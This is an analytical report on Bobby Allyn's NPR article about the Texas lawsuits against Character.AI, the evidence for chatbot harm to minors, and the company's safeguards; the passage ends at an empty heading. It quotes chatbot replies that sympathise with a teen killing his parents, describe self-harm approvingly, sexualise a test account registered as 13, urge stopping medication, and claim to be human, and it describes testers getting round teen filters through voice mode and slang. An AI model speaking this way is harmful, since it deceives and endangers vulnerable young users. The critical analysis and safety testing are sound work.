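# Bobby Allyn's NPR reporting on the Character.AI lawsuits and chatbot harms to young users

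## What did Bobby Allyn report about Character.AI?

Bobby Allyn is a technology correspondent at NPR, the American public radio network. His staff biography, KUNR's *Bobby Allyn*, lists artificial intelligence, social media and tech litigation among his subjects. He has also covered criminal justice for a Philadelphia station, helped lead NPR's reporting on Bill Cosby's two criminal trials, and followed the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. On 10 December 2024 NPR published his article *Lawsuit: A chatbot hinted a kid should kill his parents over screen time limits*. It covered a federal lawsuit in which two Texas families accused the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, of harming their children. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* and MPR News' *Lawsuit* are local stations' reprints of the article.

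### The app and the lawsuit

Character.AI belongs to Character Technologies, a California company that former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded in 2021. Its characters are companion chatbots, AI programs that hold continuing conversations in the persona of a friend, partner, therapist or fictional character. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) defined the category a little more broadly, including ChatGPT when someone relies on it for emotional support. Torney directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for children.

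Users can make their own personas by typing in a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting. They can also add a longer "definition", usually some sample dialogue. The greeting is the only line that appears exactly as the user wrote it. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a conversation, generates the rest. This account comes from the families' lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (2024), in *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*. It helps their case because it makes the company the author of the replies. Nitasha Tiku, who covers tech culture for The Washington Post, described the technology similarly in Texas Standard's *Texas parents sue after AI chatbot suggests self-harm to child* (2024). She explained that nobody programs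 what a bot will say and that the models are "sort of like people-pleasers", so when users complain about their parents, the bot tends to amplify the complaint.

The average user spent 93 minutes a day on Character.AI in September 2024, 18 minutes more than the average TikTok user spent on TikTok, according to market data in The Washington Post's *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024).

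The Texas complaint, the document that opened the lawsuit, runs to 126 pages and sets out allegations that no court had tested when it was filed. It relies mainly on product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. The families argued that the app's design was defective, that its makers didn't adequately warn of the dangers, and that they were careless towards customers they knew were minors. Matthew Bergman, the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, told The Washington Post that this branch of law exists to put the cost of safety on "the party most capable of bearing it".

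### The two children and the screen-time message

The court papers identify the children only by their initials. B.R., a girl, was 9 when she first used the app and 11 when the families sued. Her mother alleges that it exposed her to "hypersexualized" material, which led her to develop sexualized behaviour early. Most of Allyn's article is about J.F., a 17-year-old boy. His parents say that one chatbot described self-harm to him approvingly, that he then harmed himself with a bot's encouragement, and that the conversations convinced him his family did not love him.

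The message behind the headline was a reply to J.F.'s complaints about limits on his phone use. Allyn quotes two parts of it, and Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* prints a longer version. The reply first describes the rule, a nightly window from 8 PM to 1 AM, which it counts as six hours (it is five) and calls "getting so much worse". It then asks what he does with the rest of the day. Most outlets picked up the next passage, in which the persona says it is "not surprised" by news stories like "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse". It continues, "stuff like this makes me understand a little bit why it happens", and ends with "I just have no hope for your parents", followed, Allyn adds, by a frowning emoji.

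The lawyers say the family's limit was two hours of free time a day, which does not match the window in the message. The rule may have changed over the months, but the complaint does not explain the difference.

Allyn writes that the bot "sympathized with children who murder their parents", but he unfortunately leaves out its line about understanding why such killings happen. That line supports his summary more than the two parts he quotes do. BBC's *Chatbot 'encouraged teen to kill parents over screen time limit'* includes it.

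Allyn then reports that the families deny their children's conversations were "hallucinations", the term researchers use for a chatbot's tendency to make things up. The families call them "ongoing manipulation and abuse". This argument matters more to the case than any single message, because a claim of defective design requires the replies to come from how the makers built the chatbot. A defence lawyer would presumably present them as rare errors in a technology that is right most of the time. The introduction to the complaint likewise calls the promotion of violence "not aberrational but inherent" in the design. Allyn quotes the lawyers as describing encouragement "designed to and that did incite anger and violence", whereas their closest paragraph, on the pattern of chats, describes encouragement that "incited J.F. to anger and violence". In Allyn's version, the lawyers allege a purpose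 as well as an effect.

Some facts that other outlets thought important are missing from the article:

- J.F. is autistic. Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) put this in the headline.
- The families wanted the court to take the app offline until the company could show that it had cured the defects. Allyn describes the accusations but not this demand.
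- J.F. was 17 when his parents sued, but he was 15 when he began using the app in April 2023, and they found the chats that November. So he was 15 or 16 when he had the conversations that Allyn describes a 17-year-old as having. The lawyers blur this too: on their first page they write of a "17-year-old-son".

### Where the story came from

Almost everything Allyn reported about the children came from the plaintiffs' lawyers. He worked from the complaint, and the Social Media Victims Law Center supplied the two screenshots that ran with the article. He also interviewed Meetali Jain, whose organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, also represents the families (Allyn calls it the Tech Justice Law Center). Jain called it "preposterous" that Character.AI advertised the service as suitable for young teenagers. Allyn could usefully have added that the app-store rating had risen from 12+ to 17+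 that July. Jain still had a point, because in August a tester had opened an account with a birth date that made the user exactly 13.

Character.AI users can rewrite a bot's reply, which the app then labels "edited", so a sceptic might wonder who wrote the worst lines in the screenshots. Allyn explains this feature and reports the lawyers' assurance that nobody had edited any of the chat logs they cite. The complaint contains a narrower statement, that the plaintiffs "have not edited the screenshots". That covers doctored images, while the lawyers' assurance to Allyn also covers replies rewritten in the app. He does not report any independent check of the logs.

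A Character.AI spokesperson declined to discuss the pending case with Allyn but pointed to the company's guardrails, the filters and rules meant to stop harmful replies, including a separate model for teenagers. Google, a co-defendant, had rehired Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, but stressed that it was a separate company. José Castañeda of Google sent a statement about its "cautious and responsible approach". Neither founder responded. Allyn also read a Reddit page devoted to the app and found many users describing love for the bots or obsession with them. He does not count the posts or give the users' ages, so the posts show that such attachments exist but give little indication of how common they are among children.

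Unlike Allyn, Tiku interviewed J.F.'s mother, whom the court papers call A.F. A.F. told The Washington Post that she first thought a real person had written the messages, and that learning they came from software made it worse. She had compared the dates of the chats with the changes in her son and thought they matched. She said mental health professionals shrugged when she brought up the chatbots. The interview also revealed that J.F. did not know about the lawsuit, so in every version of the story, his side of the conversations comes from screenshots and from what he had told his mother.

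Allyn reports the family's conclusion through the lawyers, with no parent, child, doctor or named independent researcher speaking about the case. Tiku's interview with a plaintiff lets readers see how the family reached that conclusion, though it is still one party's account and Tiku's reporting relies on the same screenshots.

### "Hinted", "suggested", "encouraged", "told"

The message compares a phone rule to a decade of abuse and presents the killing of abusive parents as understandable, but it contains no instruction. "Hinted" seems defensible. The full headline, that the bot hinted he "should" kill them, is a bit stronger than the text, since calling an act understandable is not the same as recommending it. The body of the article uses "sympathized", which fits better.

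Other headlines went further. Tech.co's *Chatbot Told Our Child to Kill Us, Say Parents in Lawsuit* uses the strongest verb, "told", which nothing in the message supports. Law360's *Character.AI Encouraged Child To Kill His Parents, Suit Says* (2024) and the BBC used "encouraged", Bloomberg Government used "promoted", and Popular Science and The Washington Post used "suggested". Nearly all of them marked the claim as an allegation, as NPR did with the word "Lawsuit", but the Post's headline states the suggestion as a fact and then mentions that the mother is suing.

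Most of this variety comes from the complaint, which describes the chatbot's message inconsistently. The first page says the app "informed" J.F. that murdering his parents was "a reasonable response". A section heading says it "encouraged" him to murder them, while the detailed history says only that it suggested killing them "might be" reasonable. The phrase "reasonable response" is the lawyers' and does not appear in the message. Yet the opening sentence of the BBC story puts it in quotation marks straight after the words "a chatbot told", so a hurried reader will think the bot wrote it.

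The word "encouraged" is easier to defend if the screen-time message is read alongside J.F.'s other chats. A persona modelled on the singer Billie Eilish urged him to "just do something about it", meaning his parents. Other personas said his parents did not deserve to have children or to be forgiven. The plaintiffs' lawyers want a court to read the chats together, and months of such messages to a boy who trusted these characters could well amount to encouraging hostility. They are weaker evidence of encouraging murder, because the passages the lawyers quote don't specify what "something" means. A headline that ties "encouraged" to the screen-time message alone loses that distinction. Allyn's headline does not, but he leaves out the other chats about the parents, which are the plaintiffs' best evidence for the stronger verb.

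### What Allyn attributes and what he states himself

In most of the article, Allyn separates allegations from facts. He uses phrases like "according to the suit" when reporting the claims that the boy harmed himself after a bot encouraged him, that the company should have known its product could be addictive, and that the bots endanger thousands of children. He treats the earlier Florida case over a 14-year-old's death the same way.

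Allyn's attribution is looser in the opening. In the first paragraph he writes, without attribution, that the app exposed a 9-year-old to sexualized content, "causing her to develop" the behaviour that her mother describes. He puts a few of the words in quotation marks, which shows that he is drawing on a document, but he doesn't name it yet. In the second paragraph he states as fact that a chatbot "gleefully described self-harm". He uses "allegedly" in the third, and explains in the fourth that all of these are allegations in a lawsuit. Reporters often open this way, and anyone who reads all four paragraphs will not be misled, though someone who sees only a two-line preview might be.

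The girl's case also unfortunately comes first, though it has less evidence behind it. The complaint includes many screenshots in its pages on J.F. but quotes no conversations in its pages on the girl, B.R. It says she used the app for almost two years, but only "on information and belief", the phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show. The complaint therefore offers very little support for the boldest causal statement Allyn makes in his own voice.

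"Gleefully" is also Allyn's word. In the chat that the lawyers reproduce, a persona called Shonie confides that it used to hurt itself when it was sad and that "it felt good for a moment", then says it fears J.F. will not love it now that he knows. Allyn's quotation stops after "good". The tone of the original is closer to a confession between close friends than to glee. The lawyers object to that intimacy and compare the shared secret to the way groomers win a child's trust. "Gleefully" makes the bot sound crueller and hides the intimacy that worried the lawyers most.

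Later in the story, Allyn says companion apps are popular with preteens and teenagers but cites no source. He also cites official warnings about young people's mental health as background, adding that "some researchers", whom he does not name, think the bots could isolate young people further.

### Later coverage and uptake

This seems to be Allyn's only article on Character.AI or on chatbot harm to minors. A radio segment may exist, but none has been found, and the ten recent pieces on his KUNR page cover other subjects, including prediction markets and Elon Musk. Earlier in 2024 he reported on ChatGPT's humanlike voice and OpenAI's policy on erotica, which are at most loosely related. When NPR returned to teenagers and chatbots in autumn 2025, health correspondent Rhitu Chatterjee covered the subject in a radio item, *As more teens use AI chatbots, parents and lawmakers sound the alarm*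 (2025), and an advice piece for parents, *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025).

Legal Reader, a legal news site, lists Allyn's December 2024 article as a source for its piece on the lawsuit. The piece states as fact that the boy "did attempt to engage in self-harm after being encouraged" by his chatbot, whereas Allyn had qualified the claim with "according to the suit".

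Torney also cited Allyn's article in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Torney said that children were using chatbots "with real harm already documented", and the first footnote cites six items for that sentence: two New York Times stories, announcements by federal and state officials, and Allyn's article, which is credited to NPR without his name. The sentence makes several claims, and the footnote does not match each one to a source. Still, "documented" is a strong word to rest even partly on Allyn's article, which reported what two families alleged.

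## How strong is the evidence that the chatbots caused harm?

Torney's word "documented" covers three claims: that the chatbots sent the messages, that the children came to harm, and that the messages helped cause it. For J.F., the public evidence is fairly good on the messages and on the harm, but much weaker on the link between them. For B.R., it is weak on all three claims. The families later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbots were to blame.

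### Did the chatbots send the messages?

J.F.'s parents took the screenshots after they found the app on his phone in November 2023. Their lawyers say the screenshots show a fraction of the conversations and that Character Technologies has the rest. The lawyers also told Allyn that nobody had edited the cited logs, which is useful but comes from one side of the case. Rewritten replies carry an "edited" label, but this helps verify the lawyers' claim only if the label already existed in 2023 and would have appeared in the screenshots. Allyn described the feature in December 2024, more than a year after the chats.

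The company's own records could have settled most of this. A court would have needed at least:

- The full conversations, including what J.F. typed before each reply. A user can ask a persona to play a cruel part, and a screenshot that starts halfway through would not show the request.
- The definitions of the personas, to separate what their creators wrote from what the model added.
- Account details and time stamps, to confirm who was typing and to compare the chats with the changes in his behaviour.

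The parents could hardly have produced all this evidence themselves. According to the complaint, chat histories are hard to download and are sometimes lost when the app is upgraded. J.F.'s iPad may hold more, but he changed the passcode and refused to unlock it.

Without the full chat logs, outsiders also can't tell how typical the hostile replies were. To the lawyers' credit, the complaint includes two replies that count against its case. One character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to call a hotline first. Another criticised him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention. The lawyers say these were the few such replies his mother found.

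Forgery still seems unlikely. The replies come from several personas and fit the people-pleasing behaviour that Tiku described. Testers posing as children have since received harmful replies from the app. Character Technologies had the original chats, so it could have exposed a fake. B.R.'s case has no quoted chats to authenticate.

### What happened to the two children

J.F. lives in Upshur County, Texas. The complaint describes him as a kind boy with high-functioning autism who had struggled at school just before the pandemic and then thrived when he was home-schooled. His parents banned social media, limited his screen time and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI was still rated 12+, so he could install it without asking them.

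He did so around April 2023. Over the following months, the complaint alleges, he almost stopped talking, hid in his room, lost 20 pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He asked to go back to public school that autumn, but his parents thought he had become too aggressive for it to be safe. They took him to a psychologist and other therapists, without success. When his mother took his phone in September, he pushed her, and when she took it again in late October, he punched, kicked and bit her. About a week later she found a message in which he urged a younger sibling to download Character.AI, which led her to the chats. She also found photos of injuries he had given himself.

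In September 2025, his mother told a Senate subcommittee that he had needed psychiatric hospitalisations and was living in a residential treatment centre under constant monitoring (A.F., 2025, *Testimony of A.F*). She said he had had homicidal thoughts and had once harmed himself in front of her and his siblings. She also said the company had compelled him to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his clinicians' advice. If so, his own account exists but isn't public.

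A.F. said the bot told her son in the screen-time message that killing his parents would be "an understandable response". Her wording is closer to the bot's than the complaint's "reasonable response".

All this comes from his family and their lawyers, and no doctor has spoken publicly about him. But the complaint includes a photograph of his mother's injuries, and the defendants could have checked the records of his hospital stays. There is little reason to doubt that he became seriously ill.

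The account of B.R. is much less detailed. When she was 9, a sixth grader at a youth group showed her the app. She then downloaded it, "presumably" registering as someone older, and her mother found out in October 2024. The complaint alleges that she developed sexualised behaviour early and became dependent on the app, but it gives no examples of the behaviour, no date when it began and no diagnosis.

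Press reports differ on the children's ages mainly because they give ages at different times. Popular Science gave J.F.'s age when he first used the app, while Allyn gave his age when the families sued. Texas Standard reported that the app showed sexualised material to "an 11-year-old girl" for two years, but she was 11 at the end of that period.

### Did the chats make J.F. ill?

The lawyers say that J.F. had never been violent or harmed himself before, and that he changed soon after installing the app, when nothing else in his life had changed as far as his family knew. They also argue that he began to say things that resembled what the bots told him. The bots treated his parents' rules as cruelty, and he threatened to report his parents for child abuse. The bots also cited Bible passages to argue that Christians are sexist and hypocritical, and he gave up church and said he did not believe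 in God. When his mother asked about his injuries, he told her that the app had taught him to self-harm.

The Shonie chat is probably the best evidence, because the lawyers say the persona raised self-harm without J.F. asking. Most of the other replies repeat complaints he had already made, so some of the quarrel with his parents must have come first. The replies could still have made the quarrel worse, and several go well beyond what he had said. For example, when he called his parents overprotective "to a degree", a bot replied that they were "way too protective".

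The timing is less clear-cut than it looks. Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025), based on an interview with his parents, now publicly named as Mandi and Josh Furniss, describes him shoving his mother when she threatened to take the phone they had given him six months earlier. If this was one of the autumn fights in the complaint, they gave him the phone in spring 2023, at about the same time as he got the app. Any change in him after he started using Character.AI could then also be an effect of having the phone. His parents believed he used no social media, but they didn't know about Character.AI either. One bot reply also mentions his "not being able to sleep", which could have worsened his mood whatever he was doing at night.

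The World Happiness Report (2026) found that young people who spend very long hours on any internet activity tend to be less satisfied with life, even if moderate use of that activity is associated with higher satisfaction.

He may also have been vulnerable already. He was autistic, had struggled at school, and was at an age when mental illness often begins. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak age of onset at 14.5, so some boys like J.F. fall ill at 15 without ever using a chatbot. His vulnerability doesn't rule out harm from the app, since, as the lawyers say, a product can do the most damage to the people least able to cope with it.

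His condition after he lost access is hard to interpret. Tiku interviewed his mother around the time of the lawsuit, more than a year after the discovery. Chiriguayo and Ta report in *Some teens’ relationships with chatbots can spiral toward danger* that his mother had taken him to the emergency room for self-harm the night before. If the chats were the main cause, one might have hoped for some recovery by then. But the chats could have done lasting damage, and he may have found another way to use the app, as he had told his parents he would.

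It seems likely that the chats made J.F. angrier at his parents, and plausible that they contributed to his self-harm. It is unclear whether he would have become ill without the chats. Dated notes from the therapists who saw him in 2023 would probably help answer that more than further screenshots would.

### The 40% rise in sadness

Allyn places the lawsuit within a youth mental health crisis. In the version on Michigan Public, he cites US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy for surveys in which one in three high school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness, a 40% increase over ten years ending in 2019. That is a relative increase, from a little under one in four students to one in three, or about ten percentage points.

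The period ended two years before Character Technologies was founded, so its chatbots cannot have contributed to the rise. Allyn doesn't claim that they did, but his next paragraph opens "Now add into the mix the rise of companion chatbots", which encourages readers to see a single trend. If anything, the figure is a reason for caution about individual cases, because when a third of teenagers already report persistent sadness, many who start using a chatbot will be sad for other reasons.

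### Does loneliness lead to chatbots, or the reverse?

The largest recent survey has the same difficulty. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though Gault does not say how much more. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so companion use is not confined to young people without close friends in person.

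The survey can't show cause and effect because it compares different people instead of following the same people as they start or stop using AI. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as bullying or a move to a new town, may lead to both. The Gallup researchers say they can't tell these possibilities apart from their findings.

Several studies suggest that distress often comes first. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, followed Chinese adolescents over time. According to Nagata and colleagues' summary, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is the most direct evidence against the plaintiffs' view of causation. But the journal received the paper in September 2023, so the data predate most teenage use of companion chatbots, and the study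 covered more kinds of AI than chatbots.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two chats about a school problem. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised always to be there. In the other, it was supportive but reminded the child that AI has no feelings. The children rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 out of 5, against 2.83 for the other. Those who preferred the warm one had more stress and anxiety and weaker relationships with family and peers. Because the children only read transcripts, the experiment shows which children the warm style attracts, not what months of use would do to them. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a survey at a single point in time, likewise found more AI dependence among adolescents who reported anxiety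 or emotional abuse.

### Studies that follow users or change their use

The closest research to the Texas cases is a survey of Character.AI users, but its subjects are adults. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users who came for companionship had lower wellbeing, while heavier use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. People with few offline friends were more likely to come for companionship, so it is again unclear whether using chatbots this way lowers wellbeing or people with lower wellbeing are more likely to use them this way.

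Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult American users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing later (the standardised coefficient was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). They did find a tiny indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people still using the app heavily at follow-up had lower wellbeing. Someone one standard deviation above average in initial use would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route.

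Zhang and colleagues think the explanation is that chatbots replace time with people, and heavier users did spend less time with others in person. But they measured that time only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and wellbeing, so they can't tell which changed first. Almost 63% of the original sample also dropped out, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could still have missed the people who fared worst.

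Randomised trials give better evidence about the direction of cause and effect, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming.

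In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after people went back to AI (−0.16). Participants who took the longer break also met more people in person. This is the best evidence here that AI use can cause loneliness, but participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. Also, 84.4% of them mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, so the result is weak evidence about teenagers attached to a persona.

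### Benefits and rare harms

Some users seem to benefit. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults that linked companion use to higher wellbeing, most strongly among the lonely. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the last survey, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted loneliness. Neither study randomly assigned people to use chatbots, so the benefits are no better established than the harms.

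Teenagers' own descriptions are mixed too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teens. The posts described comfort and practice for real relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. Users felt guilt or grief over the companion even though they knew it was artificial.

Chatbots could severely harm a few children even if their average effects are small. In the 21-day trial, perhaps 90 people used the chatbot, so a harm that affected one user in a thousand would most likely not have appeared. Among millions of users, the same harm would affect thousands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but it also noted a lack of systematic studies, so its finding doesn't show that chatbots are safe.

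The most worrying figures come from a survey of 3,466 American adolescents that Nagata and colleagues discuss. Of those surveyed, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported this more often. The figures rest on recollections that nobody appears to have checked against chat logs, and they don't show what the teenagers did afterwards. Even if many respondents misremembered or exaggerated, messages like those J.F. received would not be isolated cases. But Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far does not point to chatbots as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

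## Which design choices are blamed, and what did Character.AI change?

Whether or not the chats made J.F. ill, the app produced them, and the families' lawyers blame the way Character Technologies built it. They also complain that the company reveals little about its model. Companion chatbots generally produce a reply in five steps:

1. Long before the chat, the company trains a language model on a huge amount of text, then adjusts it towards replies that people like.
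2. When a user opens a chat, the app gives the model the persona's name and description, plus any sample dialogue the creator wrote.
3. The app adds the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. The model continues the whole text a word or part of a word at a time. Chance plays a part, so the same message can get different replies.
4. Filters check the reply and block it if they detect something forbidden.
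5. The app displays the reply as a chat message. If the user leaves, it may send a notification to bring them back.

In the screen-time exchange, J.F. complained about his phone limits, and the model generated a reply his companion might plausibly give, one that took his side. A remark about children who kill their parents is a plausible next line in an angry conversation about parents, even if it is a terrible thing to tell a teenager. The miscounted hours also fit this explanation, since the model was continuing a text rather than calculating.

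The filters then let the reply through. It contains no sexual language and no instruction, so a filter for those would probably miss it. Catching it would have required judging how an angry 15-year-old might take the comparison.

### Where the alleged defects come in

The lawyers attribute the bots' agreement with J.F. to their training. Language models tend to be sycophantic, the people-pleasing that Tiku described, because developers reward replies that seem helpful and polite. When J.F.'s mother forgot to buy him an electric pencil sharpener, a persona called Astolfo said it was as if his parents wanted to "kill your hobbies so you have no joy in life". But sycophancy doesn't explain every reply in the Texas complaint. The Billie Eilish persona called J.F. a "spoiled kid" for not standing up to his parents, and a persona named Bully Xiao was rude to him, presumably because its creator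 wanted a bully.

Users write the persona descriptions, so the company could try to blame them for what a persona says. The lawyers cite tests to show that the model can override a description. Beth Dutton, a test character whose creator specified that she would never kiss anyone, kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another character, told never to swear, listed swear words on request, and in a new chat it gave some after hesitating. Descriptions are therefore poor safety rules, though Bully Xiao suggests that they still have some influence.

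The bots' humanlike style comes partly from the model and partly from the app's interface. The bots stutter, type "Uhm" and often insist that they are real people, and the app shows the three dots that messaging apps use when a person is typing. The lawyers want all this removed, along with the word "I". Users would lose nothing without the dots, but a fictional character who can't say "I" would be of little use for role play. The lawyers also object to the lifelike voices, but subscribers only got these in November 2023, the month J.F.'s parents found his chats, so the voices can explain little of what happened to him.

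The lawyers blame the sexual role play on both the training text and the filters. The tester who registered as a 13-year-old in August 2024 talked to a persona that the app had recommended. The tester typed 80 words, including "I missed you, dad", and the app generated 4,135, turning the scene into sexual abuse. With so little input, it is hard to argue that the tester led the bot there. Warnings about inappropriate content appeared but did not stop the abuse.

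The claim that the company built the app to reward long use has weaker support. Garcia (2025), the mother in the earlier Florida case, told senators that the company designed its chatbots to keep children "endlessly engaged". The Texas lawyers say the motive was to collect conversations for training. They infer this from the app's finances. By their figures, it cost about $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 subscribers paying $10 each, so long free chats mostly lost money. Those losses could equally have come from a start-up spending investors' money to grow.

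The app's age check before chatting was weak because it took users' word for their age. But the lawyers say the app made no distinction between adults and minors when J.F. used it. If so, even a reliable check would not have changed the replies he got.

### The safeguards, from the notice to the ban

The oldest safeguard is a line in the chat window, which used to read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" By November 2024, after the Florida suit, Character.AI had changed it to describe the bot as "not a real person" and tell users to treat its words as fiction. The new wording is clearer, but the bot can contradict it. When a tester asked one bot about the change, it claimed to be real and suggested the notice was "something new they're testing". RetailWire reported that in December the company promised more prominent warnings on personas that play doctors or psychologists. Reddit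 posts analysed by Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that even users who believe the notice may grow attached to a bot.

*Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) describes the suicide-prevention pop-up, which directs users to a US helpline when the software detects references to suicide or self-harm. J.F.'s lawyers say he saw nothing like it in 2023. The complaint also cites an October 2024 test in which reporters at the news site Futurism could often discuss suicide openly without triggering the pop-up, and could ignore it when it did appear.

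The separate model for teenagers was a more ambitious change because it altered how the app generated replies as well as what it blocked. Futurism reported in November 2024 that Character.AI had promised the model, and the company described it in a blog post on 12 December, three days after the Texas families sued. The model was meant to steer teenagers away from "sensitive or suggestive content", a phrase that covers sexual role play but less clearly covers a bot siding with a child against his parents. It could only protect teenagers who gave their real age.

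Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) pointed out that in December 2024 parents still had no clear way to learn that a child was using the app. In March 2025, Character.AI added a weekly report for parents that showed the teenager's time on the app and favourite characters. But the teenager had to enter the parent's email address, so the report would not have helped J.F.'s parents, who didn't know he had the app.

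The time alert appears after an hour and prompts the user to choose whether to keep going, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. A user who spends the average 93 minutes a day would see it about once a day and could choose to continue.

On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies went much further, announcing that by 25 November it would end open-ended chat (free conversation with a persona, without a fixed task or script) for everyone under 18. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in stages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives 25 November as the date the ban took effect. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the affected group at about 10% of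 20 million users.

The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". None of the earlier safeguards really dealt with that question. Filtering out bad replies can't stop a lonely child from relying on a persona that is always available.

To enforce the ban, the company introduced age assurance, which means estimating or checking users' ages. It combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The system first looks at account data, and adults it wrongly flags as minors can send a selfie. PiunikaWeb (2025) found that the checks were running only in the United States at the deadline, while users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand saw none. Outside the US, the ban presumably still depended on the age users had typed in.

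### What the tests found

Two child-safety assessments came out between the teen model and the ban. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps, run with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation, and rates the whole category "Unacceptable" for minors. Testers easily got round Character.AI's guardrails for teenagers, and Common Sense Media's *Character.AI* adds that switching to voice mode removed the guardrails altogether for some testers.

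That is a serious fault that ordinary testing by the company should have caught. The assessment is less useful for judging how often the chatbots give harmful replies, because the testers were trying to elicit them and the published summaries give no counts. Its list of known harms also repeats the Texas families' allegations as facts, so its rating isn't fully independent of the lawsuit.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025, does give counts. Working with the Heat Initiative, another advocacy group, adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened accounts for them. They chose ten popular bots for each child and told every bot the child's age within five minutes. After a 15-minute chat they dropped the bots that gave only perfunctory answers, and went on to longer conversations with the remaining 26. In about 50 hours they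 logged 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The researchers counted each bot reply with harmful content as one "harmful interaction". Their list of harmful content is very broad and includes flirting, excessive praise, cuddling and failing to challenge a stereotype, so a long romantic scene could count as dozens of harmful interactions. They don't say how many replies the bots gave in total, so the share that was harmful is unknown.

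The individual conversations are more persuasive than the total. A Star Wars persona advised a researcher posing as a depressed 13-year-old to stop taking her prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from her parents. Another researcher, posing as a 15-year-old, said his father wanted to shoot up the factory that had fired him, and a persona modelled on the American football player Patrick Mahomes called this "definitely understandable". J.F.'s bot had said much the same about children who kill their parents, so this kind of sympathy continued under the teen model.

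The filters worked some of the time. They stopped several scenes from becoming sexual, but one persona responded by urging a 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. They blocked a phrase about self-harm and offered a helpline, but when the researcher switched to a slang term, the bot replied "that sounds nice". They also stopped one "child" from typing her age when a bot asked for it, which kept out of the chat information that should have made the bot more careful.

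Adults posing as children are an imperfect substitute for real children. Campaigners are not the only ones to use this method. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes Meta's contractors reportedly using it on Character.AI and other chatbots. An adult tester knows which replies would be newsworthy and may continue a scene that a child would leave. The ParentsTogether researchers sometimes raised the sensitive subjects themselves. But such tests could also understate the danger, because an hour of testing can't reproduce months of attachment. Although they are good evidence of what the app would say to an account registered to a child, they are poor evidence of what most children saw.

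There is little evidence from after the ban. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried and failed to reproduce replies from 2025 that Kentucky's attorney general cites in a lawsuit against the company. That is mildly encouraging, but Oberoi doesn't say how many personas he tried, for how long, or what age he gave. If the ban was working, he must have used an adult account, in which case his test is weak evidence of what a teenager who got past the age check would see.

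### Should under-18s be kept out?

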